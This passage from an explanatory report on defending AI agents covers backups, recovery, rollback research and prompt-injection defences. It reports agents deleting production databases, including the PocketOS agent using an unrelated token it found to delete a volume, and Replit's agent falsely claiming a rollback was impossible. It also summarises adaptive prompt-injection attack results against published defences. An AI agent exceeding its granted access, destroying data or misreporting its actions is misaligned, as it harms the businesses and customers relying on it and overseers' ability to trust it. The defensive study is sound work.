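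For the booking company, the milestones of a refund might be finding the booking, matching the payment and sending the reply. Ordinary software can check all three in the database, so the model can't get more money just by claiming progress. An agent stuck on a directory that never finishes updating would reach no new milestone and soon run out of budget.

An attacker can also use up a spending limit on purpose to cause an outage. If the company limits spending to $100 a day for all tickets, 21 tickets that cost $4.92 each will exhaust it, and the agent will stop answering everyone until midnight. A cap of $0.50 per ticket raises the number to 200, which an attacker can still easily reach with a script.

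Separate allowances for each customer limit the damage, but only if the company knows who is writing. When tickets arrive by email, a stranger can pick a customer, forge her address and use up her allowance, which shuts her out. A rate limit on the single database key causes a similar problem because it counts all customers as one caller, so the stranger's queries leave fewer for everyone else.

If a circuit breaker counts every error as a failure, an attacker can also trip it by making the agent send queries that are bound to fail. The breaker should count timeouts and service faults but ignore errors caused by bad input. Slow queries can still cause real timeouts, which the breaker would count.

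When a limit is reached, the safest response is usually to slow down or hand the ticket to a person. The company could also keep part of the budget for signed-in customers who are travelling that day, since a delayed refund does less harm than a missing hotel room. However, an attacker who sends thousands of tickets can fill the staff's queue as well.

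## Why weak backup and recovery plans make the damage worse

Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives, whereas a flooded service usually works again once the requests stop. Companies set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the company is willing to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long its service may be down. If the booking company sets the first at one hour and the second at four, it accepts losing up to an hour of bookings and turning customers away for up to four hours.

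What a company loses depends on where it keeps its backups, which credentials can delete them and how long they take to restore, regardless of the recovery targets it has written down.

### The newest copy the credential could not reach

After a deletion, the real recovery point is the newest copy that the deleting credential could not reach. Suppose the booking company takes 24 bookings an hour and its agent deletes the database at 15:00. The company has three copies, and their fate depends on whether the agent used the database key or a token for the whole cloud account:

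| Copy | Age at 15:00 | Deletion with the database key | Deletion with the account token |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Live replica on a second server | Seconds | Lost | Lost |
| Snapshot in the same cloud account | 30 minutes | Intact | Lost |
| Nightly export at another provider | 13 hours | Intact | Intact |

The replica copies every change to the main database within seconds, including the deletion. If the agent has only the database key, it can't change or delete the snapshot, so the company can restore from it and loses 12 bookings. An agent with the account token can delete the snapshot as well. The company then has to restore from the nightly export and loses 312 bookings, even though the backup schedule is the same in both cases.

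Discovering a mistake late also means restoring from an older backup. Railway, a hosting company, keeps daily backups for six days and weekly backups for a month, according to its customer guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. If a company's agent put the wrong check-in date on every booking ten days ago, all the daily backups contain the wrong dates, and the company needs a weekly backup from before the mistake.

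Downtime has four parts:

- **Detection** lasts until someone notices the damage.
- **Decision** lasts until someone has chosen what to restore and from which copy.
- **Restoration** is the copying of data back and the restart of the service.
- **Reconciliation** is the work of matching the restored data with what has happened since the copy.

Faster backup software shortens only restoration. Reconciliation can go on for weeks after the service is running again.

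### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software with which car rental companies manage reservations, payments and vehicles. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026, Friday. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the account by the company's founder, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes.
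2. It met a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.
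5. Railway's software carried out the request at once. The backups stored in the same volume disappeared from view with the database.

The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had planted an instruction or asked the agent to delete anything, so the case is *accidental*.

Crane detected the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could find was three months old. After PocketOS restored it, customers could use the software again, but the reservations made since the backup were missing. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was also still billing some recent customers who had no account in the restored database, and he expected that mismatch alone to take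 weeks to fix.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that it had, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. Two days later Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on the token and the single request, but differs on other points:

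| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The deletion destroyed them | They only looked unavailable in the dashboard |
| Tokens | Every token has full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice was not obvious |
| Recovery | No answer after 30 hours | All data recovered, with no timings |

Railway was better placed to know what remained on its own disks, and the recovery supports its account of the first point. But Crane had read the documentation correctly, and in October 2026 Railway's guide still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Even if a backup exists, it is of little use to a customer who can't see or restore it when he needs it.

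Abdelwahab describes offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps in case of hardware failures and data-centre disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups. He does not explicitly say that Railway used these copies for PocketOS. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, attribute the recovery to the provider's own backups, which is consistent with his description. PocketOS therefore recovered its data from a copy that it had not known about and that Railway had not promised to restore.

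OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. That figure seems to come from Crane's post, where it refers to how long he had waited for an answer. His customers were using the old data by then, and the full data returned about three days after the deletion.

### Two other Railway customers

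Another Railway customer had made the same API call eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes two volumes that were stopping a database from starting. An attempt to fix this by deleting one of them removed the wrong one, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

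The employee did not mention disaster copies. If Railway kept them for every customer, as Abdelwahab later wrote, one may have existed for this volume. The data had not been recovered by the end of the public thread.

A third customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after Railway had published its account of PocketOS. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* reports that a children's education business lost its booking, customer and financial records. The command in the title deletes a whole group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer did not say whether an agent had run it.

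The customer asked for the same check that had helped PocketOS. According to the reply pinned as the solution, the PocketOS deletion was an infrastructure event because the volume itself was gone. In this case, the volume was healthy and the database had carried out a valid command, so Railway could not reverse it unless the customer had made backups.

A provider can restore a missing volume whole, but replacing a working volume with an older copy would also erase everything written since. This difference doesn't explain why Railway could not restore a disaster copy elsewhere and let the customer extract the lost tables. Its willingness to do so seems to be a matter of policy, so customers can't count on it. docrocket-mad fairly complained that the PocketOS post had made Railway's protection look broader than it was.

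Before restarting anything, the same customer saved the database's files as they were, then tried to rebuild the lost tables from PostgreSQL's internal log of changes. Saving the files first is worth copying, because a restart or a hurried repair can overwrite the remaining data needed for recovery.

### The course platform that lost its snapshots

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, including the database with two and a half years of students' work. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer using the agent, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata). Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported it in March.

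Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and relies on a state file listing those that exist. He had moved to a new laptop without this file, so Terraform treated the platform as if it did not exist and began building it again. He stopped it and asked Claude to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the state file from his previous computer.

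Claude unpacked the old file over the new one. It then said it would use Terraform's `destroy` command because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted everything listed in the old file, which meant the live platform. It also deleted the database's automated snapshots.

This deletion was also accidental, and Grigorev blames himself. Claude had advised him to keep his new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

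Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick response, he had moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. The nightly backup had run at 2:00 and the deletion happened at about 23:00, so the newest scheduled copy was about 21 hours old. Grigorev reports that one table came back with 1,943,200 rows, but he doesn't say how recent the restored snapshot was.

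PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered using a copy that the provider held and the customer's credentials could not access. But these are published cases in which recovery succeeded, so they are little evidence of how often providers have such a copy.

### A day offline with good backups

Matrix.org runs a large server for the Matrix messaging network. On 2 September 2025, its engineers were repairing a second database when they ran a command on the wrong machine and deleted the main one. No AI agent was involved. The engineers had a weekly full backup, daily backups of what had changed, and a continuously archived log of every change, all stored offsite. The service lost no data, but it was down for just over 24 hours.

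The engineers began the restoration at 17:30 UTC, a quarter of an hour before the service went down:

| Stage | Duration |
|---|---:|
| Extracting the weekly full backup | 13 h 51 min |
| Repairing the restore software | 2 h 2 min |
| Adding the daily backups | 40 min |
| Getting the database to start | 57 min |
| Replaying the log of later changes | 5 h 27 min |
| Restarting the service | 1 h 33 min |

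Most of the delay came from the size of the database, which held 51 TB and transferred at about 3.7 TB an hour. At that speed, a company with a recovery time objective of four hours could restore a database of at most 15 TB, even if every other stage took no time. The engineers had also expected to replay an hour of changes from the log in ten minutes, but it took about 18 minutes. They have since made the daily backups more frequent, because backups load much faster than the log.

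Their restore drills had already exposed the software fault that caused the two-hour delay, but the engineers had fixed it on the drill machine and not on the production servers. They also needed some luck to recover all the data. The script that archived the log had failed earlier that afternoon, so some of the latest changes existed only on the server with the deleted database, but the engineers could still copy them from there.

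### What each safeguard covers

Ordinary backups work well against the mistakes that agents make. Kaya and colleagues tested 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting all its rows, on four database systems. Without any preparation, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database system caused permanent loss. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, none did. This shows that the vendors' instructions are correct, but real recoveries are harder than these tests, in which the researchers took each backup just before the mistake and made no legitimate changes in between.

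| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | A deletion that someone notices soon | Overwritten data and late discoveries |
| Point-in-time recovery | A harmful change at a known moment | Loss of the log along with the database |
| Copies under separate credentials | Misuse of a production credential | Changes since the latest copy |
| Unalterable copies | Misuse of an administrator's credential | Wrong data already in the copy |
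| Restore drills | Backups that turn out not to work | Differences between the drill and production |
| Change logs | Uncertainty about what the agent touched | Changes that the log does not record |

Soft delete works only if it covers every way of deleting data. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour grace period while its API had none, and agents mostly use APIs. Abdelwahab reports that API deletions now have the same 48 hours, and that Railway delays the deletion of backups too. But a volume deleted at 17:00 on a Friday would still be gone before staff returned at 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. Some databases allow far less time, such as ClickHouse, an analytics database that by default lets users restore a table only within eight minutes of dropping it.

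Point-in-time recovery restores a full backup and then replays the log of later changes, stopping just before the mistake. It suits a command like docrocket-mad's. The operator has to turn it on beforehand, because Railway's version can't return to a time before its first full backup. Railway restores the data into a new database beside the original, so the operator can compare the two and copy back only the missing rows. A restored database may contain more or less than the operator expects. On MySQL and MariaDB, Kaya and colleagues found that an administrator account created during the mistake survived the restore, because the backup covered only the application's data.

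Keeping a backup under separate credentials protects it from whatever happens to the original. Kaya and colleagues let small language models work on databases with default settings, and the agents caused permanent data loss in 392 trials. In 215 of these, the only loss was a backup table stored beside the original. Some agents had been told to remove everything that was not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. Others needed to free disk space and chose the backup as the easiest thing to delete. The researchers develop a database tool themselves, and larger models might choose better. But a backup under another credential would have survived with any model.

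The backup system should fetch the data itself, using a read-only credential. If the production server sends the data instead, its credential should allow adding new copies but not deleting old ones. Railway's example for offsite exports creates the storage inside the same project as the database, so a token that can delete the project could probably delete the exports too. Railway also mentions storage outside its platform, which is safer.

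*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an insurance analysis of AI losses, lists three remedies for the PocketOS arrangement: a separate account, a separate region or unalterable snapshots. A separate region is the weakest of these because it protects against a fire in a data centre but not against misuse of a token that works in every region.

The storage service blocks everyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting an unalterable copy until a set date. Grigorev chose a weaker protection, versioning, which keeps earlier versions of each file but lets someone with enough permission remove them. Unalterable copies cost more because the company has to pay to store them until the date passes. They may also contain personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase, so the company has to erase it again whenever it restores a copy.

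A company can find out whether its backup and recovery plan works only by running a drill. The blogger Voss recounts how GitLab, the code-hosting company, lost 300 GB of production data in January 2017 and then found that none of its five backup mechanisms had been working. Railway recommends restoring a backup on a schedule and recording how long the restore took and how old the data were. These two numbers are a company's actual recovery time and recovery point, which it can compare with its objectives.

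Every night, Grigorev's automated drill creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It stops the database and keeps it as a spare until the next night. The count shows that the database starts and that the table is readable, but it would not reveal that an agent had put wrong values in those rows. A better check would also compare some recent records with another source, such as payment receipts.

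### Logs that show what the agent touched

After an incident, someone has to work out what changed, and the agent's account is unreliable. Replit's agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, at least 149 of 739 trials with damage ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of those 149, the agent wrote no report, mostly because it had run out of turns. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the database with its earlier state instead of relying on the agent's report.

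A log can make that comparison quick. This one, for PostgreSQL, keeps the old version of every booking that someone changes or deletes:

```sql
CREATE TABLE changes (
  changed_at timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
  ticket_id  text,
  operation  text NOT NULL,
  old_row    jsonb NOT NULL
);

CREATE FUNCTION keep_old_row() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
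BEGIN
  INSERT INTO changes (ticket_id, operation, old_row)
  VALUES (current_setting('app.ticket_id', true), TG_OP, to_jsonb(OLD));
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER keep_old_row
  AFTER UPDATE OR DELETE ON bookings
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION keep_old_row();
```

The company's server sets `app.ticket_id` before the agent starts on a ticket, so staff can list everything the agent changed while it worked on the stranger's complaint. The log also records bookings that disappear because an agent deleted the customer they belonged to. It doesn't record commands that empty or drop the whole table, because those commands don't process rows one by one. The agent's role needs no access to the log, but the log is in the same database, so the company should send copies elsewhere. The log also contains customers' data and needs the same protection as the bookings.

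With such a log, staff can reverse the agent's changes without erasing everyone else's. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when someone edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the saved original erased the later edit every time. A merge kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph and stopped for human help if both changes affected the same line. They also tested a conditional reversal in a database, which for a booking might look like this:

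```sql
UPDATE bookings SET check_in = '2026-12-18'
WHERE id = 2041 AND check_in = '2026-12-01';
```

The statement restores the old date only if the booking still has the date the agent wrote. If a colleague has since corrected the date, the statement matches no row and leaves the correction alone. In the tests, this check protected later changes in every case. The researchers made the changes one after another, so they did not test what happens when someone edits a record during the recovery.

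### Research on undoing an agent's actions

Researchers have tried to build undo into the software that runs agents. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed that people check an agent's results after it has acted, which is often easier than judging its code beforehand. For this to be safe, each action needs an undo, or else a limit on the damage it can do. Their system offers two ways to undo a change to a database:

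- **Reversal.** The database saves the change immediately, and a language model writes a second command to reverse it. Other users can carry on working, but the model may write the wrong command. The system can try out both commands on a small test database first.
- **Versioning.** The database holds the change in an open transaction until a person accepts or cancels it. The cancellation is reliable, but other users may have to wait.

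Later work often extends reversal to tasks that span several services, where no single database can cancel everything. The idea comes from sagas, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. If software books a flight but can't book the hotel, it cancels the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares compensating steps when it plans the task, and STRATUS has an undo agent that works backwards through a list of completed actions. *POLAR* itself works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before approving the tool call.

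SagaLLM uses a language model to choose the compensating steps and their inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model can make mistakes in these choices too. For a company with a fixed set of tools, it is safer to have developers write each tool's reversal once and test it.

Rewinding an agent can also cause new damage. Many agent frameworks let a user return the agent to an earlier checkpoint, which restores its conversation but not the outside world. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank, then rewound it to before the payment. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a rewind and in none of the 10 without one. The bank could detect repeated requests, but the model wrote a new reference number each time, so the second payment looked like a new one. A reference number built by software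 from the ticket and the refund, as described for retries, would have been the same both times.

An insider can also misuse the ability to rewind an agent by reusing an approval. After a manager approves deleting one customer's data, an employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and has it delete another customer's data instead. This worked in both of the researchers' attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible calls to block such repeats, but they have not built it yet.

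*AgentRewind* (2026) takes a step towards safer rewinding by restoring the agent's conversation and working environment together, while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. This works for files in a sandbox, but it can't reverse a bank payment.

*Cordon* (2026) therefore describes software that can roll back local changes but holds anything that leaves the system, such as a message or a network request, until it has checked that the agent had the authority to send it. For the booking company, even a simple ten-minute delay on outgoing messages would give staff a chance to cancel a batch, but every legitimate reply would also go out ten minutes later.

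Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often a tool's effects are irreversible. They sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| R0 | No outside effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1 | The earlier state can come back exactly | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or open-ended work | 39 | 7.3% |
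| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything are classed as irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they may be too optimistic. One of the two authors reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions. He agreed with 75 of 148 labels and chose a more severe class for 67.

Few agent systems offer a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the area where current production software falls furthest short of its design.

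### When there is nothing to restore

A backup can't undo a leak. If the booking company's agent sends one customer's travel plans to a stranger, the company still has the data, and its recovery point and recovery time are both zero. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) similarly notes that deleting the record of a message does not retract it from the recipient. The company can only limit further harm, tell the people affected and make up for their losses.

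Staff should deal with leaked credentials first, because an attacker can keep using them. They should revoke the old key at the service that issued it, since creating a new key doesn't disable the old one. Revocation may interrupt the company's own service for an hour, but that is usually less harmful than leaving the key active. Staff then have to search the issuing service's records for anything done with the key between the leak and its revocation. An attacker may have used it to create another key or account, which would still work after the old key was revoked.

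If the agent posted the data in public, staff should save a copy as evidence and then take the post down. This prevents new readers from finding the post but doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

Next, the company has to work out whose data leaked. The change log above doesn't show this because it records only changes, not reads. Staff need the host's record of tool calls and their results, which shows what entered the model's context and what the agent sent. Without it, the company may have to assume the agent sent all the bookings and warn every customer. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours from discovering a breach of personal data to report it to the regulator, which leaves little time to reconstruct the record by hand.

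A useful notice lists exactly which data leaked and what customers can do about it. A customer can replace a leaked card number or password, but not her date of birth. If the leak lets a stranger know when she will be away from home, she may want to change her trip, and the company could pay the rebooking fee.

After an agent sends wrong messages, the company should send the same recipients a correction before they act on the mistake, though some will already have done so. A customer who received a false cancellation may already have paid for another hotel, and reinstating her booking would leave her with two rooms. The company then has to refund one of them, which may mean paying the other hotel. An agent can draft the refund offers, but a person should approve them, since the agent that caused the problem may still have the planted text in its context.

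## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Backups and corrections help only after an agent has done harm. To prevent that harm, a company can make the model less likely to follow planted text, or it can limit what the agent can do when the model follows it anyway. Limits give the stronger guarantee because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model writes.

### Trained models and filters

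Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. They can also change the prompt, either by marking or encoding untrusted text to make its origin clear (spotlighting) or by repeating the user's request after that text (prompt sandwiching). They can also add a filter, a separate program, often a small language model, that checks incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection.

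Developers often tested these defences on a fixed list of attacks, which says little about an attacker who rewrites a failed attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Their software proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the best versions and tried again. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. These are the automated results for eight of the defences against prompt injection:

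| Defence | Method | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter incoming text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76% |

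Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The share of attacks that MELON let through rose to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their software had ample computing power and, when it attacked a filter, received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who files tickets gets much less feedback. But human competitors also succeeded with limited information. Together they broke every scenario in a selected set, while the software broke 69%.

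*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a weaker attacker. A language model rewrote each attack six times. It received only the success rates of the previous versions, and no information about which defence was in use. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%. PIGuard and Protect AI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agents needed.

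Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. Without any defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for more specific requests. In the vaguest tasks, an attacker can present the harmful action as one more item of work, so a filter has no suspicious wording to find. The booking company's agent does this kind of task all day, since its actions depend on what each ticket contains.

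In one narrow test, ordinary code protected secrets better than the model did. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups that held secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked the model's answers, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest for a fixed secret that software can search for, and much harder for something like a customer's travel plans.

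Training has improved since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests, as the 0.2% rate for a single attack on Opus 5 shows. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that people in a public competition on Gray Swan's platform breached the defences of frontier models. A resistant model helps, and a filter can stop crude attacks if it leaves enough of the text intact, but neither justifies giving the agent access to every record.

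### What a person can approve

To decide which tool calls need a person's approval, a host can use tool annotations, which are optional labels that a server attaches to its tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four, each with a cautious default:

| Annotation | Meaning | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True |
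| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside its local environment | True |

The server writes these annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them against the tool's code. A malicious server can mark a deletion tool as read-only, and a host that skips approval for read-only tools would run it without asking. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

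Even honest annotations are limited because they describe a tool, while the risk often lies in a particular call. A tool that runs any SQL statement can count bookings or delete them, so one label has to cover both. `find_booking` is read-only, but it can still fetch a record that another tool sends to a stranger. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) reports that developers have made five separate proposals for new annotations. These would give hosts more information, but a dishonest server could falsify them too.

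Approval also comes late, because a poisoned tool description influences the model before there is any call to approve. The harmful call still needs a person's approval, though that person doesn't see the text that prompted it. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that this early influence turns people into a "rubber stamp".

The number of approval requests also matters. If the booking company handles 300 tickets a day with four calls each, staff have 1,200 calls to approve. At ten seconds a call, that takes three hours and 20 minutes, and few people would still be reading closely at the end. Beretta, Carlock and Pease warn in *MCP Tools* that users sometimes accept several calls automatically without checking the inputs or outputs. There is little evidence on approval fatigue. The study in which 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command measured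 how people respond to one bad request, so it doesn't show how their attention declines after hundreds of harmless ones.

The company would do better to ask employees for approval rarely and show them more detail when it does. It could let lookups through and require approval only for large refunds, deletions and messages to new recipients. Ordinary software should write the approval request, because a hijacked model could describe its own call misleadingly. For a deletion, the software could run the statement in a transaction, count the rows deleted from every table and then roll the transaction back. The employee would then see that the statement would delete 26,400 rows from four tables, even though it names only `customers`.

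### Narrower credentials and fewer tools

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. The booking company's single key does the opposite. To answer a question about a booking, the agent could use a database role like this one:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, hotel, check_in, status)
  ON bookings TO ticket_reader;
```

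PostgreSQL rejects a `DELETE` from this role and any query for a column outside the list, such as a passport number. The role doesn't keep customers' data separate, so the company still needs the row-level policy and per-user tokens.

An agent can issue refunds without holding the write access they require. The company can give it a refund tool whose only argument is the booking number. The server behind the tool looks up the amount and returns the money to the card used to pay. An attacker's planted text might still trigger a refund that isn't due, but the attacker couldn't use it to set the amount or collect the money.

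| Access | With the single key | For one refund ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | Read and change every record | Read five columns of the customer's own bookings |
| Refunds | Any SQL statement | One tool that pays back the original card |
| Messages | Any recipient | A reply to the customer |
| Scripts | Available | Not available |
| Lifetime of the credential | Until someone revokes it | 15 minutes |

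If the host doesn't connect a tool, the model can't call it, and the tool's description can't influence the model. The host has to choose the tools before the model reads the ticket's text, for instance based on the category the customer picked in the form. If the model could add tools later, instructions planted in the ticket could get it to do so.

A short token lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used, but not what a hijacked agent can do before its token expires. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The NSA notes that MCP's core specification does not require tokens to expire or rotate, so a company using MCP has to set the lifetime in its own login service.

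Separate credentials for staging and production help only if the agent in staging cannot read the production ones, as the PocketOS agent could.

Permissions also tend to grow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent whose owner grants it broad access to finance, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the workflow can then do everything the agent can, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's own identity. The guidance also warns against checking permission only when a system starts, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

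OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions someone has authorised. Software can partly address this by making rules for each task. In a system called Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary code checks every tool call against them.

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that Progent cut the attack success rate in this test from 39.9% to 1.0%. In their own test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to Progent by hand did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They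 used one attack template and call the result a single small data point. Ma and colleagues' stronger attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of access. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

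- [A] It processes untrusted input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's trifecta but covers more, because [C] includes changing data as well as sending it. It therefore also applies when planted text makes an agent delete records, an attack that needs no outbound channel.

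Meta's examples include a travel assistant much like the booking company's agent. It reads the web and has the user's private information, so it has [A] and [B]. Meta limits [C] by asking a person to confirm every reservation or payment and letting the assistant open only web addresses from trusted sources. A coding agent with access to production systems has [B] and [C] instead, so Meta filters what the agent reads by author.

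The booking company's agent has all three properties, and [A] has to stay because strangers write the tickets. The company could remove [C] by letting the agent only draft replies and refunds for staff to send. But staff would again face 1,200 approvals, and Meta acknowledges that a design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Per-user tokens and a reply-only message tool would weaken [B] and [C] without removing them. The agent would still technically break the rule, but a stranger could get little except his own data.

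An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The planted text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

Meta points out that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The agents at Replit and PocketOS had only [B] and [C], which the rule allows, and still deleted production databases.

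### Plans made before reading untrusted text

Planted text usually works by adding a step that the user never requested. A host can prevent this by having the model write the whole plan before it reads any untrusted content. For a refund question, the plan might be to fetch the booking, fetch the payment and reply. If the ticket then contains an instruction to delete customers, the host won't carry it out because the plan doesn't include a deletion.

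A fixed plan controls which tools run but not what goes into them, so the text can still affect the planned steps. A stranger can enter someone else's booking number, and the text can mislead the model that writes the reply about what happened to the refund.

It also requires knowing the task in advance. The instruction "deal with this ticket" isn't enough to make a plan, because what needs doing depends on the ticket's contents. The company could write separate plans for common requests, such as refunds and date changes, and use the ticket only to choose among them. An attacker could then still trigger the wrong plan, but couldn't create a new one.

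### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with checks on the data passing through it. A privileged language model writes the plan but never reads untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that can't call tools. This separation was Willison's idea.

Suppose an employee asks for an answer to ticket 881, which is about a refund. In simplified form, the process would work like this:

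1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program:

```python
ticket = get_ticket(881)
booking = find_booking(ticket.booking_id)
reply = quarantined_model(
    "Explain the status of the refund.", ticket.text, booking)
send_message(to=ticket.sender, text=reply)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model doesn't see the results.
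3. The interpreter tags each result with its source and the people allowed to read it. The ticket's readers are its sender and staff. The booking's readers are the customer who made it and staff.
4. The quarantined model reads the ticket and writes the reply. Because the reply draws on both the ticket and the booking, only people who may read both may read it.
5. Before `send_message` runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Here the policy requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the text.

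If the stranger enters the number of customer 318's booking, the permitted readers work out as follows:

{stranger, staff} ∩ {customer 318, staff} = {staff}

The stranger isn't permitted to read both sources, so the interpreter blocks the message. If he enters his own booking number, he is a permitted reader of both and gets his answer. Any instructions in the ticket reach only the quarantined model, which may follow them and write nonsense but can't add a line to the program.

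### CaMeL's results and successors

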